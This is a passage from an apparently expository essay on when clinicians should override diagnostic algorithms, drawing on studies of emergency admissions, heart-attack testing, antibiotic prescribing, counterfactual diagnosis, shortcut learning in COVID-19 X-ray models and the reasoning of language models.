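The covariance also sets a lower limit on the value of that contribution. Within an indistinguishable group, no model in the class can reduce the average squared error by more than 2α compared with predicting the group's average. A prediction that starts from the average and adjusts it for the doctor's decision *Ŷ* reduces the error by Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² / Var(*Ŷ*). Because *Ŷ* lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so this reduction is at least 4 Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)². If that is more than 2α, the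 adjusted prediction has a lower average squared error in the group than any model in the class.

For the bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues chose shallow decision trees, which sort patients using at most three yes-or-no questions. They used 2,893 patients to form the groups and the other 724 to test them. Exact matching had divided the 2,893 patients into 669 groups, while the new method produced seven. Within these seven groups, the doctors' decisions were still related to the outcomes, most strongly in one medium-risk group. The doctors admitted everyone in the highest-risk group, so their decisions there could not help predict which patients would have worse outcomes.

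Across all patients, the mean squared error fell from 0.1442 when the researchers predicted each group's average to 0.1362 when they also used the doctors' decisions. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped heavily, and the researchers did not consider the improvement significant. Comparing separate intervals is a weak test when both sets of predictions are for the same 724 patients, so there may still be a small gain. But the result does not support asking for a doctor's opinion on every patient just to improve the prediction.

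A hospital could instead use the doctors only where they help. For each of the seven groups, it can admit everyone, send everyone home or leave the decision to the doctor, which gives 2,187 possible policies. One policy automates only the highest-risk group, 7.6% of decisions, by admitting all of them. It admits 99.7% of patients with adverse outcomes and needlessly admits 77.0% of the others. These rates are the same as the doctors' own, because the doctors already admitted everyone in that group. Another policy leaves only the middling group to the doctors and automates 86% of decisions. It admits 97.4% of patients with adverse outcomes and needlessly admits 53.6% of the others.

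The choice between these policies again depends on the threshold. For every 1,000 patients, automating 86% of decisions would miss about 10 more adverse outcomes and avoid about 136 needless admissions, so it is the better policy if a miss is less than about 14 times as bad as a needless admission. Guidelines rule out this policy because they require any such rule to catch at least 99% of the patients who need care. The figures may also make the policy look slightly better than it is, because with 2,187 candidate policies and only 724 patients, some will do well by luck.

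### Outcomes that nobody sees

The bleeding studies have a weakness that affects most research on clinicians' judgement. A doctor's decision often determines whether anyone finds out if it was right. If she sends a patient home without testing him for a heart attack, for example, nobody learns whether he had one. Computer scientists call this the selective-labels problem, because the data contain the correct diagnosis (the label) only for patients the doctor chose to test.

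Selective labels can make good judgement look like error. Suppose 100 patients have identical records. The doctor tests the 50 who look ill, and 20 of them have a blocked artery. An algorithm trained on the tested patients will give everyone with this record a 40% risk, so it will predict 20 blockages among the 50 she did not test. If only 5 of those 50 had one, she made good use of information missing from the records, but anyone who trusted the algorithm's estimate would think she had missed 20.

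In the bleeding studies, admission may have helped to create the outcome. A patient in hospital is more likely to have urgent treatment than an identical patient at home, and that treatment counted as evidence that the doctor had been right to admit him. Alur and colleagues reply that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, decided on the treatment, and that readmissions would reveal patients whom doctors had wrongly sent home. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, so the 42 correct pairs out of 44 probably overstate what the doctors knew.

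### Tests for heart attacks

In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019), the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer studied 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital. They trained an algorithm on 16,405 variables to predict whether a test for a blocked coronary artery would find one. They used the algorithm only to identify groups of patients for whom doctors might be making mistakes, and then looked at what happened to those patients rather than assuming that a doctor who departed from the prediction was wrong.

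Among tested patients, about 1% of tests in the tenth with the lowest predicted risk led to treatment for a blockage, compared with 55% in the tenth with the highest. The researchers calculated that 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 for each year of life saved. The doctors evidently saw a reason to test the low-risk patients, but it seldom turned out to be a good one.

The untested patients were harder to judge. Doctors tested only 38% of patients even in the highest-risk group. The algorithm's predictions implied that testing the remaining high-risk patients would have found 2,738 blockages, ten times as many as doctors had found in the same sample, which the researchers thought implausible. Doctors had information that the algorithm lacked, including the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers added ECGs for the patients who had them,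 the estimated risk fell for 97.5% of patients and for all the highest-risk untested patients.

The researchers checked whether this side information justified leaving the patients untested by looking at their outcomes over the next 30 days. Guidelines recommend considering a test when the chance of a serious heart problem or death in that time exceeds 2%. In the two highest-risk groups of untested patients, the rate was 8.3%. These groups contained fewer than 1% of all untested patients, but for them the algorithm's warning was mostly sound.

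Doctors might have recognised the danger and still decided against testing, for instance because a patient was too frail for the treatment. But they would then at least have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless. Among high-risk patients who had neither the test nor an ECG, the 30-day rate was 4.3%, compared with 7.5% for all high-risk untested patients in the same comparison, so the doctors' knowledge explains part of the gap. The lower rate is still more than twice the guideline threshold, which suggests that the doctors had not suspected a heart attack.

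A natural experiment supports this interpretation. Some shifts at the hospital tested more patients than others, and which shift patients saw depended largely on when they happened to arrive. Extra testing made no detectable difference to patients overall. But among the highest-risk patients, mortality over the next year was about 2.5 percentage points lower on the shifts that tested most than on those that tested least, a relative reduction of roughly a third. This comparison assumes that the shifts did not differ in any other way that affects survival.

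The researchers also looked for the source of the errors. The model that best predicted whom doctors would test used 49 variables, while the best model of patients' actual risk needed 224. Doctors also tested patients with chest pain far more often than their risk warranted. Chest pain is a real sign of a heart attack, but a nurse had recorded it on arrival and the algorithm had already used it. Once the researchers accounted for the algorithm's full prediction, a risk estimate based on symptoms alone did not help predict who had a blockage. Like the doctor who feels tight muscles after the algorithm has counted the tenderness, these doctors gave full weight to a sign whose leftover likelihood ratio was close to 1.

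### Antibiotics for urinary infections

An ideal study would have the correct diagnosis for every patient, whatever the doctor decided. *Machine learning and physician prescribing*, by the economists Ribers and Ullrich, came close with 48,406 consultations in Denmark. In each one, a general practitioner suspected a urinary infection and sent a urine sample to a hospital laboratory. The result took about three days, so the doctor had to decide whether to prescribe an antibiotic immediately or wait. The tests showed whether each patient had bacteria in their urine, even if the doctor had not treated them. The prescribing decisions therefore don't create a selective-labels problem, but the choice of which patients to test still does, so the results may not hold for patients whose doctors sent no sample.

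The algorithm used each patient's age, sex, past prescriptions, earlier test results and much else from Danish registers. Given one patient with an infection and one without, it ranked the infected one higher 72% of the time. It had no access to symptoms or anything else the doctor learned during the consultation.

Among patients with the same predicted risk, those whom doctors treated were more likely to have an infection than those left untreated, so the doctors had information that the algorithm lacked. The difference was largest at intermediate predicted risks, where its predictions were least certain. Doctors made many mistakes when the predicted risk was very low or very high. Only 27 of the 100 treated patients with the lowest predicted risk had an infection, while 81 of the 100 untreated patients with the highest predicted risk did.

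Some of this side information seems to have come from the dipstick, a quick urine test that doctors used in 72% of consultations, most often for patients at middling risk. Doctors prescribed to 65% of infected patients when they used a dipstick, compared with 48% when they did not. But information that the algorithm lacks can also mislead doctors. Dipsticks often give false positives, and doctors made worse decisions for uninfected patients when they had used one.

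Doctors can also depart from predicted risk because of their values. Ribers and Ullrich write the payoff of a decision as −α*y*(1 − *d*) − β*d*, where *y* is 1 if the patient has an infection and *d* is 1 if the doctor prescribes. α (not the α used earlier) is the harm of leaving an infection untreated for three days, and β is the harm that each course of antibiotics does by encouraging resistant bacteria. Prescribing is better when the risk is above β/α. This is the earlier threshold in another form, with β as the harm of a false alarm and α − β as the net harm of a miss. A doctor who worries more about resistance will therefore have a higher threshold. In a companion paper, *Machine predictions and human decisions with variation in payoffs and skill* (2023), they found that Danish doctors differed both in how well they diagnosed infections and in how they made this trade-off.

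To avoid choosing values for α and β, the two economists looked for a policy that would use fewer antibiotics while treating just as many infections at the first visit. Anyone who cares about both would be better off with such a policy. Under the best one they found, patients with a predicted risk of 32% or less got no antibiotics before the laboratory result, those with a risk of about 60% or more got them at once, and doctors decided for the rest. In simulation, this policy cut antibiotic use by 8.1% and unnecessary prescriptions by 20.3%, and it reversed 15% of the doctors' decisions.

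The improvement disappeared when the algorithm made every decision. Antibiotic use then rose by 7.1%, with the number of treated infections held constant. This suggests that for patients at intermediate risk, the benefit of the doctors' knowledge outweighed the harm from their errors. The simulation assumes that doctors would follow the policy and keep collecting information as carefully as before. The researchers also chose the cut-offs after seeing the results. Cut-offs based on the previous year's data achieved much less, but cut-offs updated at least every six months did about as well as those chosen in hindsight.

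Most decisions not to treat high-risk patients at once look like underestimates of the risk rather than deliberate waits to learn which antibiotic would work. The economists checked 1,820 infected patients whom the doctors did not treat at once but the policy would have. About 72% received an antibiotic once the laboratory result was in, and resistance was only slightly more common among high-risk patients whose doctors had waited.

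The Danish and American studies give different explanations for doctors' mistakes. In Denmark, predicting the doctors' prescriptions took about as many variables as predicting the infections (406 and 369), so there was no sign that doctors relied on too simple a picture of risk. The difference may be due to the task, since a general practitioner who sees urinary infections every week gets more practice than an emergency doctor gets with blocked arteries. In both studies, doctors had real information that the algorithm lacked but still made predictable mistakes, often with patients for whom the algorithm made high-confidence predictions.

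How much side information a clinician has also depends on what clinics record and which algorithm they use. The Danish registers recorded that a doctor had used a dipstick but not the result. If clinics entered the result, a new algorithm could use it, and the doctor's advantage at middling risks would probably shrink. An emergency doctor's advantage would probably shrink too if the algorithm used the ECG. A doctor who has learned when to trust her own judgement over one algorithm may therefore have to learn this again when the hospital installs a new one.

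## How does a causal explanation differ from a prediction?

A causal explanation is an account of which disease or process produced a patient's findings, and what would change without it. A prediction gives only the probability of a disease or an outcome among patients with similar findings. Most diagnostic algorithms make predictions. A clinician may be right to override an algorithm even when both have the same facts about the patient, because she may know how those facts came about. Her causal reasoning justifies an override only if her decision depends on what caused the findings or what would change without that cause.

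### Three questions about one patient

Suppose a 70-year-old smoker has chest pain. His doctor may want to know how likely he is to have a blocked coronary artery, given his findings. This is a question of association, and anyone with records of enough similar patients can answer it by counting. The doctor may also want to know what would happen to him if a surgeon opened the artery, which is a question of intervention. Or she may want to know whether the blockage is causing his pain today. This is a counterfactual question, about what would have happened to this patient had one thing been different. The blockage explains his pain if he would not have had it with a clear artery.

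The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges these questions on a "Ladder of Causation", with association at the bottom and counterfactuals at the top. Strobl (2023) writes in *Counterfactual Formulation of Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease* that a method that solves the problem on one rung also solves those below it, but not those above.

Counting outcomes in medical records is not enough to show what a treatment does, because doctors choose whom to treat. If they open arteries mainly in the sickest patients, treated patients may die more often than untreated ones even though the treatment saves lives. *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine* therefore argues that even an almost perfect prediction of who has a disease does not show how to treat them. To deal with this problem, the American study of heart attacks compared hospital shifts that tested many patients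 with shifts that tested few.

With randomized trials, we can answer questions about interventions, but counterfactual questions may remain open. Suppose half the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who take a placebo. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill without it and prevent everyone else from recovering. Both possibilities produce the same trial results. But for a patient who took the drug and stayed ill, the first implies that he would have stayed ill anyway, and the second that he would have recovered without it. To choose between them, we need to know something about how the drug works. A causal explanation of one patient's illness has the same weakness, since it usually rests on assumptions about mechanism that we cannot fully check against the data.

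### The likelier disease and the likelier cause

*Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2020) defines diagnosis as finding the diseases most likely to be causing the patient's symptoms. The researchers, who worked at the company Babylon Health, argue that this is a counterfactual task, and object that diagnostic algorithms instead rank diseases by how likely the patient is to have them. Their example is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Many elderly smokers have emphysema, a lung disease, so an algorithm may rank it highly. But emphysema is unlikely to have caused these symptoms, and a good doctor would suggest something that could have, such as angina.

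The two rankings can differ even when both diseases can cause the symptom. Suppose disease A affects 20% of people and causes the symptom in 2% of them, while disease B affects 0.5% of people and causes it in 90% of them. Other causes produce the symptom in 0.5% of people, and all these causes act independently.

Among a million people, 200,000 have A, which causes the symptom in 4,000 of them, and 5,000 have B, which causes it in 4,500. Other causes produce it in 5,000. These figures add up to 13,500, but only about 13,440 people have the symptom, because a few have it from two causes and are counted twice.

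To find how likely a patient with the symptom is to have A, we count everyone who has both A and the symptom. That includes the 4,000 people in whom A causes the symptom and 1,858 (about 0.948%) of the other 196,000 people with A, in whom B or something else causes it. The total is 5,858, or 43.6% of everyone with the symptom. The same calculation for B gives 4,500 plus 4, or 4,504 people, which is 33.5%.

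To find how likely the symptom is to depend on A, we count only the people who would not have it without A. Of the 4,000 in whom A causes the symptom, about 38 would have it anyway from another cause. That leaves 3,962, or 29.5%. For B, we subtract about 40 from 4,500, which leaves 4,460, or 33.2%.

| Disease | People with the disease and the symptom | Chance that the disease is present | People who would lose the symptom without the disease | Chance that the symptom depends on the disease |
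|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,858 | 43.6% | 3,962 | 29.5% |
| B | 4,504 | 33.5% | 4,460 | 33.2% |

A patient with the symptom is more likely to have A than B, but the symptom is more likely to depend on B. About a third of the people with both A and the symptom would still have the symptom without A. Almost nobody with both B and the symptom would still have it without B, so the percentage of patients with the symptom who have B is nearly the same as the percentage whose symptom depends on B.

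A doctor who wants to relieve the symptom and can treat only one disease should choose B. If A is dangerous in itself, she should care more about the 43.6%, whether or not A is causing symptoms now. Either treatment will often fail to relieve the symptom, because in about 37% of patients it depends on neither disease. The two rankings often agree. If B were half as common, it would cause the symptom in only 2,250 people, and A would rank first in both.

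### Counting the symptoms that a disease explains

Most patients have several symptoms, so Richens and colleagues generalised this calculation. Their measure, expected disablement, is the number of the patient's present symptoms that we would expect to disappear if we removed the disease:

Expected disablement of *D* = Σ *n*(*S*′) × *P*(*S*′ | findings, do(*D* = absent))

Here *S*′ is a set of symptoms the patient might have had without the disease, and *n*(*S*′) is the number of the patient's current symptoms that are missing from *S*′. Pearl's "do" means that we set the disease to absent by intervention, instead of looking at other people who happen not to have it. Suppose that removing a disease would end a patient's fever with probability 0.9 and his cough with probability 0.8, but would never end his rash. The disease's expected disablement is then 0.9 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.7.

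The calculation first uses the patient's findings to update the probabilities of everything in the model, including unrecorded causes. It then sets the disease to absent and, finally, works out which symptoms would remain if everything else stayed the same. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, sets out the assumptions. Each disease that is present either triggers a symptom or fails to, independently of the others. One trigger is enough to cause the symptom, no disease suppresses a symptom, and a background cause covers whatever the model leaves out. The example of A and B makes the same assumptions.

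Expected disablement gives a disease a score of zero if it cannot cause any of the patient's symptoms, and raises its score for each symptom it explains. Ranking diseases by probability does neither. But expected disablement counts a mild cough and crushing chest pain equally, and it gives no weight to a dangerous disease that has not yet caused symptoms. It measures how well a disease explains symptoms, so a doctor still has to decide what is most urgent.

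The researchers tested both rankings on 1,671 cases, each written by a doctor to describe a typical patient with a particular disease. Forty-four other doctors diagnosed at least 50 cases each and listed an average of 2.58 possible diseases per case. For each case, the algorithms returned a list as long as the doctor's, and a list was correct if it included the right disease. On average, the doctors were correct in 71.4% of cases, the ranking by probability in 72.5% and the ranking by expected disablement in 77.2%. Both rankings used the same model of diseases and symptoms, so the improvement came entirely from ranking diseases by expected disablement instead of probability.

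Most of that improvement was in the rankings below first place. The researchers reported the details for a companion measure, which scored almost the same and counts the symptoms that would remain if every other cause disappeared. Its first choice was only 2.5% more accurate than the first choice by probability. Over the whole list, it placed the right disease higher than the ranking by probability did in 24.7% of cases and lower in 1.9%. It helped most with very rare diseases, placing the right one higher in 32.9% of those cases. This may be because, as in the example of A and B, ranking by probability puts a common disease that seldom causes the symptom above a rare one that usually does.

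The test suited a causal measure because the doctor who wrote each case started with a disease and chose symptoms to match, so the right answer was nearly always the cause of the symptoms. The measure's advantage could be smaller among real patients, who may have several diseases at once and vague symptoms that none of them caused. However, the doctors who were compared with the algorithms could read extra notes that the algorithms could not use, which, if anything, put the algorithms at a disadvantage.

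All three researchers worked for Babylon, but the paper originally declared no competing interests. They corrected this in *Author Correction* (2021), when they also made their code and test data public. Other researchers cited the argument more readily than they adopted the method. *Systematic review*, a 2023 survey of machine learning for predicting Alzheimer's disease, repeated the case for counterfactual diagnosis but found that most of the methods it covered were still associative.

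### True patterns that mislead

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several algorithms to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One algorithm produced simple rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that this rule reflected a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

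Suppose that hospitals send asthmatics with pneumonia to intensive care, where 5 in 100 die, and that 20 in 100 would die at home. An algorithm trained on the hospitals' records will correctly give asthmatics a 5% risk of death. If a hospital then sends home everyone with a risk below 6%, asthmatics will lose the intensive care that kept their risk low, and 20 in 100 of them will die. The algorithm predicts how many asthmatics die with intensive care, but the hospital needed to know how many would die without it.

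The algorithms predicted whether patients who already had pneumonia would die, although Richens and colleagues present this as a case of misleading diagnosis. But the same error could occur in diagnosis whenever treatment affects the outcome used to train the algorithm.

A doctor who refused to send an asthmatic home on this advice would be right. She would have no side information, since the algorithm's input already included the patient's asthma, but she would know why asthmatics in the records had survived. The general argument that a statistical rule is hard to beat does not apply to her override, because that argument assumes that the future resembles the past, and following the algorithm would change how hospitals treat asthmatics. Her reason applies to every asthmatic, however, so correcting the algorithm would be safer than relying on each doctor to override it.

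A model's errors are easier to correct if people can see how it works. Neural networks were the most accurate algorithms in the original project, but the researchers rejected them for use on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, but could not tell what similar problems the networks might contain. They chose a simpler formula in which they could change the weight on asthma by hand. Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on 9,847 of these patients and tested it on another 4,352. It adds up a separate score for each of 46 features and for ten pairs of features, so a doctor can look at a graph of how asthma affects the score and redraw it. The new model also wrongly scored asthma as lowering a patient's risk. It was slightly more accurate than the less readable methods they compared it with.

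The doctors' explanation of the asthma pattern was an informed guess. In the American Association for the Advancement of Science's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they said only that asthmatics had "probably" gone straight to hospital. Caruana's slides from a 2017 talk add another possible reason, that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The new model also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause but wanted to investigate before editing those scores. Their caution is sensible because a doctor can think of a causal story for almost any surprising pattern, and some of those patterns are sound.

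An algorithm can also rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied neural networks that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. As several published studies had done, they trained networks on images of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. The 408 positive images came mostly from figures in scientific papers, and the 112,120 negative ones from one American hospital. Any difference between the sources, however trivial, would therefore help predict who had COVID-19.

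The networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. To find out why, the researchers mapped the parts of each X-ray that most affected the output. These included the lungs, but also the edges of the picture and the small letters marking the patient's left or right side. When the researchers then replaced the letter on an uninfected patient's X-ray with one in the style of the COVID-19 images, the estimated odds of COVID-19 rose, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This experiment is stronger evidence than the maps alone because it shows what the output would have been if one detail of the image had been different.

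Testing an algorithm at a second hospital will not always expose a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that some misleading differences, such as how patients positioned themselves for the X-ray, appeared in both datasets, so a network could use them and still do well on outside images. They concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. The researchers built these networks themselves to resemble published ones, so the exact figures may not apply to any particular product. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021).

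A radiologist who sees only the final probability is unlikely to spot such a shortcut. If the algorithm flags an X-ray on which the lungs look clear to her, it may have used the letter in the corner, or it may have detected something too faint for her to see. Knowing that shortcuts exist gives her a reason to distrust the algorithm in general, particularly at a new hospital, but it does not show her which outputs to override.

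### When association is enough

*Causality in digital medicine* gives the example of a shop that recommends ice cream to people who buy sunscreen. The shop only wants to guess what customers will buy next, so it doesn't need to know that hot weather explains both purchases. Some medical decisions are similar. A radiologist who reads a breast screening scan needs to know only whether the woman has cancer, because she usually has no symptoms to explain. An associative algorithm can answer that question well. It would also be good enough to estimate how many pneumonia patients will die under a hospital's present care.

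Caruana makes the same point about his own pneumonia model in a set of slides, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), where he calls the unrepaired version good for health insurers but unfit for decisions about treatment. An insurer wants to predict what will happen to asthmatics who receive the usual care, so the low predicted risk is correct for that purpose.

Even when clinicians only need to know whether a disease is present, the pattern an algorithm relies on must hold where they use it. The COVID-19 networks failed because the style of a letter on an X-ray doesn't indicate infection at another hospital. *Causality in digital medicine* describes a similar fault in networks that classified skin lesions partly by the bandages in the photographs. The features an algorithm uses don't have to cause the disease or result from it, but the pattern is more likely to hold in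 a new setting if they do.

Causes also matter less when one disease is by far the best explanation. Richens and colleagues accept that association may be enough in simple cases involving a single disease. Disease B, for example, is almost as likely to be responsible for the symptoms (33.2%) as it is to be present (33.5%). The difference matters most when several diseases are possible and at least one is common but seldom causes the patient's symptoms, as often happens in older patients.

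### How clinicians explain an illness

Experienced clinicians don't reason through causes for every patient. Psychologists think clinicians match most patients to illness scripts, which are remembered patterns of how particular diseases arise and appear. *Clinical reasoning in pharmacy* traces the term to Feltovich and Barrows in the 1980s. A script has three parts: the conditions that make the disease more likely, the fault in the body, and the consequences of that fault. A script for appendicitis might include a young patient who still has an appendix, a blockage that leads to inflammation, and pain that starts near the navel and moves to the lower right.

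The fault is the causal part of the script, but a doctor can often recognise the disease without thinking about the fault. In CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems*, Andrew Parsons, a physician who studies clinical reasoning, says that when a patient fits a familiar script, the doctor recalls it almost without effort. This leaves her free to notice a detail that does not fit, such as a recent trip abroad. Parsons considers matching a patient to a script essentially the same as what a language model does when it links a fever and a cloudy X-ray to pneumonia.

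When Henny Boshuizen and Henk Schmidt asked doctors and students to think aloud about a case, the experienced doctors mentioned biological mechanisms less often than the students did, but could explain the case in more depth afterwards. They interpreted this to mean that experience condenses biological knowledge into clinical concepts, which a doctor can unpack when a case is difficult. *Illness scripts in nursing* likewise links growing expertise with less use of biomedical knowledge, and says that scripts develop through experience with real patients.

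When doctors do reason about mechanisms, they tend to think more about the direction of a change than its size. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers and the physician Jerome Kassirer analysed a physician's explanation of a kidney disease and found that the physician traced which quantities rose and fell but seldom by how much. A doctor can use this kind of reasoning to conclude that asthma should not make pneumonia safer, but not to work out whether an asthmatic's risk at home is 12% or 20%. A doctor with good causal grounds for rejecting an algorithm's number may therefore still have no reliable number to replace it.

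Strobl doubts that clinicians usually imagine removing a disease or event. In his example, a man whose grandmother had depression becomes depressed himself after his wife dies suddenly. He drinks heavily and develops cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver. Strobl thinks the doctor compares the man with a typical person. Learning of the wife's death greatly raises the doctor's estimate of the probability of cirrhosis, while learning of the grandmother's depression hardly changes it, so the doctor identifies the death as the root cause. This change in probability is *P*(*D* | *v*) − *P*(*D*), the probability of the disease given the event minus its probability for people in general.

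This is the same calculation used in ordinary prediction, and it identifies a cause only on the assumption that nothing else in the story caused the event. If the man had already been drinking heavily and had crashed the car in which his wife died, her death would still predict cirrhosis but might not have caused it. Strobl's paper is theoretical and does not test how doctors reason, but it shows that a doctor judging causes may use the same calculation as an algorithm and differ only in what she assumes about the order of events.

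Scripts can also mislead doctors, much as shortcuts mislead algorithms. *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry* notes that the local population and its common diseases influence which scripts a clinician acquires. A doctor who moves to a region with different diseases may mistake them for the ones she knows because, like the X-ray networks, she has learned patterns that were reliable only where she trained.

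### Causal reasoning in language models

Language models make it harder to draw a contrast between clinicians, who reason about causes, and algorithms, which learn associations. In their basic training, language models learn to predict the next word from associations in text. But the text includes many statements about causes, so a model can learn that smoking damages the lungs without analysing any patient data. *Critique of impure reason*, a 2025 review of reasoning in medical language models, calls their causal abilities "a matter of debate". It reports that large models such as GPT-4 can infer which of two variables causes the other, and that this ability has helped diagnose nerve pain.

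Several groups have built tests around Pearl's three questions. One such test, CLADDER, turns formal causal problems into 10,000 questions in ordinary language. *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios* (2025) applies Pearl's questions to the interpretation of laboratory tests. For example, a question about association might be whether people with kidney disease tend to have high blood levels of creatinine, a waste product. A question about intervention might be whether a patient's creatinine would fall if he stopped taking a drug, and a counterfactual question might be whether today's result would have been normal if he had never taken it. A model can answer some of these questions by recalling a textbook, so a high score would not prove that it reasons causally when it diagnoses a patient.

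*MedEinst* (2026) uses a more direct method, similar to swapping the letters on the X-rays. It gives language models pairs of cases that differ in only one decisive fact. In one pair, the symptoms and family history stay the same, but a past collapsed lung becomes a past blood clot in a deep vein. Such clots can travel to the lungs, so the change should make a clot there a much more likely diagnosis. A model that gives the same diagnosis both times has probably matched the general picture and missed the decisive fact. A doctor who settles on a script too early could make the same mistake. But a model that changes its answer may have learned only that clots in the legs and lungs tend to occur together, so the test is better at detecting careless matching than at demonstrating causal reasoning.

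*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) draws on work by Richens and colleagues to apply counterfactual reasoning to language models that work on a diagnosis together. The earlier method needed doctors and epidemiologists to specify how hundreds of diseases produce symptoms. A language model has learned much of this from text, but nobody has checked each link between disease and symptom.

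In 2020, Richens and colleagues expected that machine learning without causal reasoning would struggle to outperform human experts in some fields. Since then, GPT-5 with a short prompt has far outscored generalist doctors on the difficult published cases in Microsoft's study. Either such models have learned some causal reasoning from text, or diagnosing written cases takes less of it than Richens and colleagues thought. Accuracy scores don't show which is true, and neither does a model's account of its reasoning, which may not describe how it reached the answer.

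In either case, a clinician can no longer assume that an algorithm lacks the causal knowledge found in textbooks. The explanation of the asthma pattern has been in print since at least 2015, and a current language model could probably give it. The model is less likely to have information about how her own hospital treats asthmatics, which patients it sends for X-rays, or why its records look the way they do. This local knowledge gives her a stronger causal reason to override the model than general medical knowledge does.

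## Does a good explanation show that the clinician is right?

A clinician who overrides an algorithm usually gives reasons for her diagnosis. Suppose a man arrives in hospital short of breath, and an algorithm estimates a 70% chance of pneumonia and a 20% chance of heart failure. His doctor diagnoses heart failure, explaining that he stopped taking his water tablets (which help the body shed fluid) ten days ago and that fluid has since built up in his lungs. Her explanation is convincing, but a wrong diagnosis can also have a convincing explanation. A colleague deciding whether to accept her diagnosis could judge her reasons or ask how often she has been right about such patients before.

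### What reasons are good for

A rationale gives other people something to check. The colleague can ask the man's wife about the tablets, press his ankles for swelling and look at the X-ray again. If the doctor had said only that the man didn't look as if he had pneumonia, the colleague could do little except decide whether to trust her. The rationale also brings out a fact that the algorithm lacked. Once somebody writes in the notes that the man missed his tablets, the next doctor can use that fact whatever she thinks of the first doctor.

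Reasons also help to predict where a judgement will fail. Past successes are weaker evidence when conditions change, but an engineer who knows why a bridge stands can work out what load would bring it down. The doctors who explained the asthma pattern could likewise foresee the danger of acting on it.

Even an impressive record of successes can be worthless as evidence of skill. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands, he infected the patients himself. Anyone who counted only his correct predictions would have thought him a brilliant diagnostician.

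Someone who prefers track records to reasons can fairly reply that a better test would have exposed the physician, whose record was worthless because he influenced the outcome. If he had written down his predictions without touching anyone, his success rate would probably have collapsed, and people would have noticed without a theory of how typhoid spreads. But somebody had to suspect his hands before thinking of that test.

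### The case for track record

Doctors have often used effective treatments before anyone knew why they worked. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades without knowing its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilize patients' moods for more than half a century, although its mechanism is still uncertain.

Treatments with a good rationale have harmed people. Surgeons long preferred to treat breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they thought that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was wrong. Oncologists also had a plausible theory for giving women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow, but that theory was wrong too. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial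 early because the people taking the supplements were developing more lung cancer and dying more often than the control group.

Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, though most start with a plausible explanation of how they should work. If theories backed by years of laboratory research fail so often, a doctor's theory about one patient, formed in ten minutes, deserves some suspicion. Doctors also make many judgements they cannot fully explain, such as how far to adjust a treatment for an older patient with three other diseases. A hospital that rejected every algorithm that lacked a clear rationale would hold algorithms to a stricter standard than its doctors.

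Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn this preference for results into a theory of when to trust an algorithm whose workings nobody can follow. Under this theory, which they call computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. For example, hospital staff may trust an algorithm's recommended chemotherapy dose because the algorithm is reliable, even if none of them could reproduce the calculation.

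Durán and Jongsma accept four kinds of evidence that an algorithm is reliable, none of which requires following its internal steps. Its developers can compare its output with known solutions and experimental data. They can also check whether a result reflects the core of the model or an accident of how they built it. A hospital can look at where similar systems have succeeded and failed, and ask experts to judge the results.

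Durán and Jongsma also doubt that an explanation can make such an algorithm transparent. The explanation usually comes from a second procedure, which produces a heat map or a simplified decision tree. The doctor cannot follow how this procedure works either, so she has to assume that it describes the algorithm correctly. This objection is fair, but explanations can still be useful. A hospital could also test the second procedure for reliability, and Durán and Jongsma would add transparency to their list of evidence.

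Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that they find some of these arguments compelling but "still see reasons for fear". One common fear they mention is that black boxes make bias harder to detect. This matters even to someone who cares only about reliability, because an algorithm can do well on average and badly for one group of patients. If it is right for 94% of the patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the total, and for 54% of the rest, it is right for 90% overall. Measuring accuracy separately in the two groups would reveal the difference, but someone must first have a reason to divide the patients that way.

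Durán and Jongsma accept that an algorithm may be less reliable in one hospital than in another. They cite Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and did not perform equally well in New York and Copenhagen. They also argue that an algorithm's reliability does not determine what a doctor should do. Two doctors may both believe an algorithm's warning that a premature baby could develop sepsis, but have different thresholds for giving antibiotics.

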